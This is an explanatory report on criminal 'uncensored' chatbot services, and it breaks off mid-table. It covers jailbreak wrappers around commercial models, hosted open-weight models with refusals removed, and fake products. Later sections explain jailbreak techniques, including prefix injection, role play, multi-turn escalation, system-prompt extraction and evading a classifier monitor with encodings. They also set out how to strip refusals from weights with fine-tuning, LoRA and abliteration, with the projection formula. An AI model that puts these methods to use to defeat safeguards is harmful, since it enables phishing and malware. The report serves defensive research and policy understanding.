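# Jailbreak-as-a-service: prompt-level jailbreaks, uncensored open-weight models, and why criminals buy them packaged

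## What is sold as an uncensored chatbot?

On hacking forums, an "uncensored" chatbot means one that answers requests ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would refuse, such as writing a convincing phishing email or a program that steals passwords. Sellers rent out access by the month or by the message, and advertise on forums, on the messaging app Telegram and sometimes on the open web. Few if any have built a language model. Some sell a company's model with manipulative text placed before the customer's question, some sell a freely downloadable model that no longer refuses, and others sell something that does not work at all. The advertisements for all three are much the same.

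### Where refusals come from

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the piece of text likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, and what it learns is stored in billions of numbers called parameters or weights. After this stage, the model does not consistently decline harmful requests. Its developer then gives it safety training, which uses example conversations and graded answers to teach it refusal, meaning that it declines requests it classifies as harmful.

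OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes two ways to train a model to handle potentially harmful requests. Under the older one, the model learned to either comply with a prompt or refuse it. That works for flagrant requests but badly for the many questions that a hobbyist and a bomb-maker might both ask. For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the safety of the answer instead. Training penalizes answers that break the company's safety policy, in proportion to the severity of the breach, and rewards answers within the policy for being helpful. A reply that explains the general idea but leaves out the dangerous specifics can therefore score well. OpenAI found that when models trained this way gave unsafe answers, those answers were less severe than the unsafe answers of models trained to refuse.

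Either method gives the model a tendency to refuse, which is stored in the same weights as its grammar and programming knowledge, not in a separate component. A cleverly worded prompt can suppress this tendency, and anyone who has the weights can remove it by training the model further or editing the weights directly.

### What surrounds the model in a commercial service

Models sometimes fail to refuse requests they should refuse, so companies that sell access to them add other safeguards. One is the system prompt, instructions that a chatbot's operator sends to the model before the user's message. An airline might use it to keep its chatbot on the subject of flights. Another is the safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them.

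Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes such an arrangement in some detail. Several classifiers run alongside the conversation, each tuned to one kind of harm. If one flags a likely attempt to produce malware or spam, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply or, in limited cases, stop it. The company also investigates patterns of violations across conversations, warns or closes accounts, blocks fraudulent sign-ups and monitors hacker forums for signs of abuse.

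All of this depends on the traffic passing through the company's own systems. Customers reach a commercial model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and receive answers using a secret key that identifies the account. They have no access to the weights, and the company can retrain the model, tighten a classifier or cancel the key. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a survey for the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho call cancelling the key "effectively a kill switch" for malware that queries a commercial model.

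Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Many of these models have had safety training and refuse some requests. But the person who downloads one writes the system prompt, decides whether to run a classifier, and has no account that the developer could close. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that rarely refuses, either because someone removed its safeguards or because nobody added any.

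Uncensored open-weight models are easy to find. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that the security company ThreatDown had counted 6,644 of them on Hugging Face, a public library of models, based on labels such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "abliterated" (abliteration is a way of editing refusal out of the weights). Users downloaded them more than 22 million times in one 30-day period. The count depends on how uploaders labeled their models, and the download figure doesn't show how many people used them or whether they committed crimes with them. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, notes that larger models generally give better answers but need more computing power, which people running a model at home have to supply themselves. This creates an opportunity for sellers to provide that computing power for a fee.

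### Three products, one advertisement

*Malla* (2024), an academic study of listings on nine underground marketplaces, found that the number of criminal chatbot services rose rapidly between April and October 2023. It also found that the services that worked either ran uncensored models or used prompt-level jailbreaks on commercial models. A prompt-level jailbreak is text that gets a safety-trained model to answer requests it would normally refuse, without changing its weights.

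Suppose a subscriber to a jailbreak wrapper wants a phishing email. They type the request into the seller's website or Telegram bot. The seller's software adds a jailbreak prompt, often as the system prompt, which a legitimate business would use for its own instructions to the model. It then sends the prompt and the request through the API to the model's provider, using an account the seller controls. The jailbreak prompt keeps the model from refusing as it ordinarily would, so the model writes the email. The seller's software delivers it to the customer under the seller's brand.

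The safeguard fails only for the prompt the model is processing. The company's classifiers and account monitoring are still in place, so the company may notice and cut the seller off, but the account it can observe belongs to the seller, not the customer.

In August 2026, ThreatDown analyzed Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that its seller had advertised as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the researchers found Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, named in the site's code as the main engine. They also got the chatbot to disclose a block of text that accompanies every request and instructs the model to answer regardless of legality.

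If the customer has instead subscribed to a hosted uncensored model, the message goes to a server that the seller owns or rents, where a copy of an open-weight model writes the email. The seller needs no jailbreak prompt, because someone has already altered the model's weights so that it no longer refuses, or chosen a model that never did. The original developer never receives the request and cannot patch the copy.

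A service called Luciferus is a probable example. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found it advertised in August 2026. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers asked the cheapest tier for a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer, it returned source code. They did not run the code, so the test shows that the chatbot does not refuse such requests, but not whether its malware is any good. Sophos considered the design more stable than a jailbreak of a mainstream model, which stops working once the vendor fixes the flaw.

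This kind of product is also sold openly. A company in Palo Alto offers hosted open-weight models with the refusals removed, and launched a cheaper one in October (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*). It markets them to security teams. These teams have legitimate reasons to simulate attacks on their own systems and complain that mainstream models refuse their requests, but the method of removing refusals is the same for any customer.

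Some of the chatbots on sale are fake. Talos tried to buy access to FraudGPT, one of the best-known. After long negotiation on Telegram, the seller supplied a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a software "crack" that would get the buyer past FraudGPT's own login page. Talos concluded that there was no working product, and several other would-be customers reported the same treatment.

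Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) nonetheless treats FraudGPT as a staple of the underground economy that now runs as a wrapper. Both accounts could be true, since anyone can reuse a name. But the Talos account is stronger because it describes an attempted purchase, and Rapid7's does not.

Other fakes deliver something, but much less than the buyer paid for. The Russian business daily Vedomosti reported in *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) that, according to experts, darknet customers are overpaying for ordinary, safe models that sellers present as special AI for hacking. Someone who asks such a bot for a phishing email presumably gets the same refusal a free chatbot would give.

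### WormGPT, the product and the name

Many of these products copy the look, and often the name, of WormGPT. Its maker announced it on Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking forum, in March 2023 and released it that June. *Hype vs. Reality*, Sancho and Ciancaglini's first survey of the subject for Trend Micro, recorded prices of €100 a month, €550 a year, and €5,000 for a private installation.

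The maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023), the investigative reporter Brian Krebs's site, that about 200 customers had paid and that the service ran on GPT-J. The research group EleutherAI published GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in 2021. GPT-J had never had safety training, so there was no refusal behavior to remove.

WormGPT's maker boasted of an enormous dataset, but Sancho and Ciancaglini could not establish what, if anything, he had used for further training. They still thought WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model on the forum. However, he told Krebs that anyone who tested it would see "no difference from any other uncensored AI". He had good reason to claim the opposite, so the remark deserves some weight.

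By the time of the interview, the maker was adding his own prohibitions on subjects including ransomware and financial crime, and he wanted people to see the service as uncensored rather than criminal. In late July he was still telling forum users that it would write malware most antivirus programs would miss. Krebs published the interview on 8 August 2023. Sales stopped the same day, and the maker blamed media exposure.

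Others kept using the WormGPT name without him. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two later bots with that name, one a wrapper on Grok and the other running on the open-weight model Mixtral. Ciancaglini and Sancho consider the chance that any newer WormGPT shares anything with the original "vanishingly small". They also found a website using the name, and are suspicious of its operators' claim to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors for an unrestricted model. Rapid7 likens the name to a generic trademark. A listing for "WormGPT" therefore does not identify the maker or the model, and a claim about what WormGPT can do means little unless it specifies the date and the seller.

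### How "jailbreak-as-a-service" got its meaning, and lost some of it

Sancho and Ciancaglini had partly predicted the wrapper business in that first survey, in August 2023. A Telegram channel was offering four new chatbots, three of them at $90 to $110 a month, and they could find no proof that any of the four worked. They thought four at once was implausible because building even one custom model takes months. They guessed that the sellers were forwarding requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts, with a jailbreak prompt added. A forum user who said he had tried another product, the $10 Evil-GPT, reported that it seemed to need an OpenAI key. The researchers acknowledged that such a service might still be good value for a criminal if it included an anonymous account and prompts that worked.

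*Back to the Hype*, a May 2024 report from Trend Micro (which now publishes its research as TrendAI), called this business "jailbreak-as-a-service", after the software industry's practice of renting out programs instead of selling them. The seller offers an anonymous connection to a legitimate model, usually ChatGPT, and promises privacy and a working jailbreak prompt that is kept up to date.

Some sellers were candid about this, but those behind BlackhatGPT presented it as a new criminal model, with demonstration videos. The researchers followed a web address visible in one of the videos and found a plain interface that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI's API. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024), which covered the company's presentation at the RSA security conference, reported that the company had found only one criminal language model, WormGPT,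 while the number of jailbreaking services was growing.

Writers have since used the phrase more broadly. Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025) applies it to both bots Simonovich examined, although one runs on an open-weight model. In their survey of the market at the start of 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho themselves say that jailbreak-as-a-service dominates, and they count fine-tuning among its methods. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Unlike a jailbreak, it changes the model's weights.

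When "jailbreak-as-a-service" is used loosely, readers can't tell whether an AI company stands between the seller and the customer and could notice and stop the abuse. This report therefore uses the narrower 2024 sense, which is selling access to someone else's model through a jailbreak wrapper. This excludes uncensored models run on the seller's own server. "Packaged service" is the broader term for any ready-to-use criminal chatbot sold by subscription or per message. The "backend model" is the model that produces the chatbot's answers, whatever name the seller advertises.

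## How does a prompt-level jailbreak work, and why does it stop working?

The seller of a jailbreak wrapper has no access to the backend model's weights and can only change its input text. That can be enough to get past refusals, because a language model receives the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the user's request as one long sequence, with markers between them. Refusal is one of the ways the model learned to continue such a sequence, and other text in the sequence can make a refusal less likely.

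### Two weaknesses in safety training

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations that later researchers still start from: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. These aims usually don't conflict, but an attacker can write a prompt in which they do. In prefix injection, one of the paper's examples, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement, such as "Absolutely!" That instruction looks harmless, and training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows it. After that opening, a refusal is unlikely. In refusal suppression, another example, the attacker forbids the phrases a model normally uses to decline.

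Mismatched generalization occurs when safety training covers less than the text from which a model learns language. That text includes many languages, file formats and simple codes, while safety training uses far fewer examples. The model can therefore understand a request written in a form it never learned to refuse.

Both explanations apply to long conversations. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) points out that a model has to keep following instructions from one message to the next, so its objective of being helpful applies, and that safety training at the time contained few long conversations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the two explanations by comparing the domains of language that a model's training covers.

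The newest research mostly studies combinations of jailbreak techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined techniques on a much larger scale for the research organization FAR.AI. They collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. Some carry the harmful request, some add a persona or a false claim of authority, some re-encode the text, and some are follow-up messages. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so a developer can't train against them one by one.

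Training can nonetheless narrow the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a fixed set of attack prompts that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 refused 11.5% of the prompts about high-risk biology, and Astra refused 97.3%. Half the prompts came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorized the attacks. The comparison favors Astra because the prompts were chosen for their success against its predecessors, but the improvement is still large. OpenAI ran the test without safety classifiers, so the results measure only the models' own refusals.

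The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, found little sign that greater capability alone helps a model resist these tricks. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defenses. Greater capability can even help the attacker. If a model understands a language or code that the smaller classifier monitoring it does not, the attacker and the model can exchange messages that the classifier can't interpret. This is another case of mismatched generalization, with the gap now between the model and its monitor.

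### The main kinds of attack

A role-play prompt gives the model a character to play or a story to write in which the harmful answer seems to belong. Disguise changes the form of the request, for example by translating it, encoding it, or presenting it as a blank to fill in a technical document. Many-turn persuasion starts with an innocent question and escalates gradually, building on the model's own replies. In automated search, software generates attacks, checks the model's responses, and keeps modifying the attacks that come closest to working.

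Jailbreak prompts differ a good deal in how well they last. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested attacks by hand on 17 popular AI products, with results current to November 2024. The most famous jailbreak, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, which asks the model to adopt a persona without rules, worked only 7.5% to 9.2% of the time, depending on the goal. Storytelling prompts worked 52% to 74% of the time, and other role play worked 48% to 70%.

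DAN is a kind of role play, so developers had evidently learned to block a well-known persona without blocking role play in general. Timm and colleagues relied on the same distinction when they rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording of widely circulated prompts.

Unit 42 also concluded that multi-turn attacks work better than single messages. For requests that broke safety rules, multi-turn attacks succeeded 40% to 55% of the time, compared with 21% to 28% for single messages. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested only the two multi-turn methods they had found most effective, while the single-message average included DAN and a training-data extraction trick that never produced harmful content. Storytelling, which takes one message, did better than either multi-turn method.

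Automated search has advanced the most since then. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers run such searches on their own models too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6 in July.

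### What a wrapper adds to the prompt

A person who wants one forbidden answer can tailor a prompt to that question. The seller of a wrapper doesn't know what the next customer will ask, so its prompt has to work without adjustment for phishing emails, password stealers and many other harmful requests. Researchers call such a prompt a universal jailbreak. It is harder to find than a jailbreak for a single question.

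The wrapper attaches this text to every request. Because it uses the API, it also controls parts of the input that visitors to a chatbot's website often can't reach. It can write the system prompt, which models treat as more trustworthy than a user's message, and it can invent an earlier conversation in which the model appears to have already complied. Timm and colleagues include both among their techniques.

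Customers don't see any of this, and when the jailbreak stops working, the seller can replace it on the server without telling them. Secrecy also protects the seller, because rivals can copy a known prompt and AI companies can block it. But a prompt may not stay secret. ThreatDown's researchers got Kriminal to disclose its hidden text, and Unit 42 extracted system prompts from legitimate products in 9.9% of attempts with its best method, which was to order the model to ignore its instructions and reveal them.

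Sending the same text with every request also makes a jailbreak easier to detect, because an AI company that identifies it in one customer's request can look for the same text in all the others.

### Five ways a wrapper fails

The most common failure is that the model starts refusing again. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may produce an answer once and a refusal the next time. Success also depends on the request, and a jailbreak that reliably produces scam letters may fail on malware. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak "universal" if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one field, so even a universal jailbreak may meet refusals on nearly one in four requests in that field. The customer can rephrase the request and try again, but they were paying to avoid that work.

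The AI company can also train the model against the prompt. As described for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces each jailbreak that testers report, fixes the weakness and tests again. It also keeps old jailbreaks to test on later models. When it tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra, none led to a successful exploit on its benchmark. A seller whose prompt becomes public therefore risks having it fail on the next model as well as the current one.

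A safety classifier may block the exchange even when the jailbreak has worked on the model itself. OpenAI tested its best automated attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, using CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after further fixes it never succeeded.

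Those classifiers cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A romance scam script would presumably fall outside all three, so a wrapper may stop producing exploits but still produce such scripts.

The fourth danger is losing the account. Customers share the seller's accounts, so one reckless customer can get everyone cut off. OpenAI reviews accounts that pass certain thresholds for biological, chemical or cyber risk, and may then add monitoring, block more requests, or suspend or ban the account. Legitimate businesses can attach an identifier for each user to their traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without shutting off the whole business. A criminal seller has little reason to provide these identifiers.

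An account can also become less useful before it is banned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher-risk, which makes the model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests. The same jailbreak could then work on one of the seller's accounts and fail on another, and the seller might take some time to work out why.

Finally, AI companies retire old models when they have better ones, and the seller must then move the prompt to a successor, which may refuse more often. GPT-6 Sol, one of the cheaper GPT-6 models, refused 79.8% of the cyber attack prompts in OpenAI's fixed set, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in five still got through, which might be enough for a patient attacker but would be too unreliable to sell as a subscription.

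A new version of a model is not always harder to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues found that none of the ten biology jailbreaks their experts had found in Grok 4.3 with their combinations still worked in Grok 4.5, but that Grok 4.5 had as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more in every other field they tested. Access to a model can also end with little warning. Days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it, which AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* attributes to an alleged jailbreak.

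### Why an occasional refusal matters more in a long task

A customer who wants one email loses little from an occasional refusal. Refusals matter more when the model works as an agent on a task with many steps, because a refusal at any step may halt the whole job.

If a jailbreak works on each request with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of finishing a task of *n* requests without a refusal is *pⁿ*. At 95% per request, a 20-step task finishes without a refusal about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99%, it does so about 82% of the time. A jailbreak that barely met the 75% threshold for "universal" would finish the 20-step task without a refusal about three times in a thousand.

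The 36% figure assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently, which is a strong assumption. At one extreme, the jailbreak might work on every request in 95% of tasks and on none in the rest. The average success rate per request would still be 95%, but 95% of the 20-step tasks would finish. Something like this is plausible, because once a model has complied several times, the conversation is evidence that compliance is normal. At the other extreme, each task might contain exactly one step that the model always refuses, such as moving the stolen data out of the network. The average would again be 95%, but no task would finish.

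OpenAI's CyberGym result suggests that the simple formula can greatly underestimate how often a jailbroken model finishes a task when the model's own refusals are the only safeguard. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a refusal that ended the task, the model would finish a 200-step task only 13% of the time. Yet the jailbroken model solved almost as many tasks as it did without the jailbreak. Refusals must have been far rarer than 1%, clustered in a few tasks, or seldom kept the model from finishing.

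If the software can retry a refused request once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance of success at each step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises to 95%. Against a classifier or an account review, though, the attempts are not independent, because each retry adds another suspicious request to the account's record, and a ban ends every later step.

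The same arithmetic favors an attacker who needs only one success. If a model refuses 95% of independent attempts, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed about 64% of the time. A wrapper that is useless to someone who wants an agent to run an entire intrusion can therefore still be adequate for getting a single piece of malware.

### How much effort a new jailbreak takes

When a jailbreak stops working permanently, the seller needs another. AISI has measured how long skilled people take to find one. Its experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that extracts answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. They have found one in every system they have tested.

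The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long an expert took to jailbreak two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Because the comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects, it shows what a determined developer can achieve but doesn't measure how fast the whole industry has improved.

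In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. So at the time of those tests, if a seller's customers wanted scam emails, an expert could find a working jailbreak in minutes.

Developers have since put more work into cybersecurity. AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its release, and OpenAI fixed what AISI found between rounds. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, including some that kept working through long tasks. Unlike a criminal, AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the monitoring model's reasoning, and could see the classifiers' verdicts as it worked. OpenAI then worked to block the specific jailbreaks, and AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

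Two months later, OpenAI reported that four private testing organizations, again working with some inside information, had found no jailbreak for Astra that met its severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then addressed. Its account of these tests doesn't include a round by AISI, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement AISI's testers would have confirmed.

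Timm and colleagues measured effort in money instead of hours. In July 2026 they ran 1,000 random combinations of their techniques against four leading models, using requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $58 and $278 each. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a statistical lower bound of $14,000 on the cost of finding a jailbreak by the same method, if one exists.

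The low prices apply only if the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took specialists to build, and the high prices only if the attacker uses nothing better than that toolkit. Timm and colleagues left out automated searches that adapt to the model's responses, which probably helps explain why they found nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol even though AISI had repeatedly broken the GPT-5.6 safeguards before launch. AISI's inside information and OpenAI's later fixes would also have contributed to the difference.

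However, a seller doesn't need to break the strongest model, only one that writes well enough for the customers. The strongest of these four cost more than a hundred times as much to break as the weakest. Kriminal and one of the WormGPT variants that Simonovich examined both used Grok. Sellers may have chosen Grok because it was easy to jailbreak, but the price of access or the ease of getting an account could equally explain the choice. The WormGPT variant also predates the version of Grok that FAR.AI tested.

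## How are the safeguards removed from an open-weight model?

Someone who has a model's weights can permanently remove most of its refusal behavior, whereas a jailbreak wrapper has to get past refusal with every request. The two main methods are fine-tuning on examples of compliance and abliteration, which needs no training.

### Fine-tuning on compliant answers

Each fine-tuning example pairs a request with the desired answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable by minimizing the sum of −log *p*(answer | request) over all the examples, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the answer. If the model gives the desired next word a probability of 1%, the penalty for that word is about 4.6, compared with about 0.1 at 90%. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is harmful, so the same procedure can teach a model to refuse or undo that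 training.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, distinguishes two kinds of training data used to remove safeguards. One contains harmful material, which also makes the model better at producing it. The other is a general dataset with the refusals deleted, so the model is trained only on examples of answering.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with very few examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave it 330 different harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Before the training, 0.3% of the answers received the worst grade. Training on 10 examples raised that to 50.0%, and training on 50 raised it to 80.3%. Using 100 examples did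 not raise it further.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are private, through OpenAI's service for fine-tuning the model on customers' data. Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. OpenAI still hosted the altered model and could have withdrawn it.

Even harmless examples can weaken refusal. In another test, ten examples with no harmful content trained the models to act as completely obedient assistants, and the rate of harmful responses rose to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama. Training Llama on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate from 0.3% to 16.1%. People who customize a model for an innocent purpose may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

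### Why so few examples are enough

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer (tokens are the words or pieces of words a model reads and writes). In the paper's tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

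They then tested the base model, which had not yet had safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell to 2.1%. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start that way don't go on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by teaching the model to begin its answers with a refusal.

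This also makes refusal easy to undo. Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples changed its predictions most at the start of the answer. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, and to 87.9% after six. Prefix injection, the jailbreak that tells the model to begin its answer agreeably, exploits the same weakness.

The evidence comes from Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. Developers can train safeguards to extend further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses harmful text well beyond the opening words.

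### Training a small addition instead of the whole model

Fine-tuning every weight of a model with 65 billion parameters takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

A layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a large matrix *W*. LoRA changes the output from *Wx* to *Wx* + *BAx*, and training adjusts only the much smaller matrices *A* and *B*. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 4 and *A* is 4 by 1,000, together they hold 8,000. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. With these sizes, the addition can change the layer's output in only four independent ways, but removing refusal is evidently a simple enough change to fit within such limits.

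Storing the frozen weights less precisely saves more memory. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 to 80 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and can fit in as little as 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 70B, the most capable open-weight model at its release, using LoRA with 8-bit weights (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). They needed one GPU and less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. On their own set of 783 harmful requests, Meta's version refused 744 (95%) and the fine-tuned version refused 5 (0.6%). With a simple prompt-level jailbreak, Meta's unaltered models still refused 35% to 55% of the requests in another test set, while two of the three fine-tuned models refused none.

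The computing time and cost then fell quickly. In the first Badllama paper, the research organization Palisade Research needed tens of hours of computing to fine-tune the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes, for under $2.50 of rented computing, and from the 8-billion-parameter version in five minutes, for under $0.50. Those prices exclude the cost of the thousands of training examples, which Palisade already had. The safety test measured whether the model tried to answer, so a model that produced gibberish could have scored well.

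This training can produce a file smaller than 100 megabytes. Anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can add the file to it and get the same result without training anything.

### Deleting the refusal direction

Abliteration doesn't need examples of compliant answers. It grew out of research into what happens inside a model when it refuses, especially *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024).

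As a model processes a request, each layer adds to a long list of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at many places in the network and kept the difference that controlled refusal best. They then divided it by its length to get a direction *r* of length 1.

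In a two-dimensional example, if the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose a new request produces the activations *h* = (2, 1). The component of *h* along *r* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2*r* = (1.2, 1.6) removes this component and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *r* because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The subtraction doesn't change the part of *h* at right angles to *r*, which is why the model can lose its refusals and keep most of its other abilities.

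Subtracting this component at every step while the model runs would work, but the same subtraction can be built into the weights:

*W′* = (*I* − *r rᵀ*)*W*

Here *W* is a matrix whose output goes into the activations, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The term *r rᵀ* picks out the part of the output that lies along *r*, and the minus sign subtracts it. Once every such matrix is edited this way, no layer can add anything to the activations in the refusal direction.

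Arditi and colleagues tested the idea on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and deleting the direction *r* largely stopped the refusals. Adding *r* had the opposite effect, and one model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results suggest that *r* causes refusals. Editing a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing.

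The edit worked less well on Llama-2 7B with Meta's default system prompt, which contains safety instructions. The edited model complied with 22.6% of a standard set of harmful requests with that prompt and 79.9% without it. The prompt offers little protection, though, because anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

The researchers also studied a prompt-level jailbreak in a small Qwen model, using a string of apparently meaningless text that defeats refusal when added to a request. The string drew the model's attention away from the harmful words, and the activity along *r* fell to about the level of a harmless request. They examined only one model and one string, but this suggests that some jailbreaks temporarily suppress the signal that abliteration permanently removes.

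### Is refusal one direction or several?

Later work has found more structure than a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found cone-shaped regions containing infinitely many directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

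*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and some components of refusal survived when the researchers deleted a direction. Yet adjusting the model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core that the different kinds share, and says their separate features mostly affect the style of the refusal.

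These results don't contradict the original experiment, because deleting one direction can switch off most refusals even if the model also represents refusal in other ways. Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof and allowed that their direction might stand for something like "harm" or "danger". Someone trying to uncensor a model cares about how much refusal survives the edit, which varies a good deal between models.

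### Is abliteration getting harder?

The developer of a newer removal method has claimed that direction-based edits increasingly fail on recent models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Young applied three or four direction-based methods to each model, as well as the newer method, which adjusts the weights without looking for a direction, until the model's internal response to harmful requests resembles its response to harmless ones.

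Each method had 100 attempts per model and the same limit on how much the edited model could differ from the original. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search.

| Model pair | Refused before editing (older → newer) | After direction-based edits, average | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31.3% → 42.1% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
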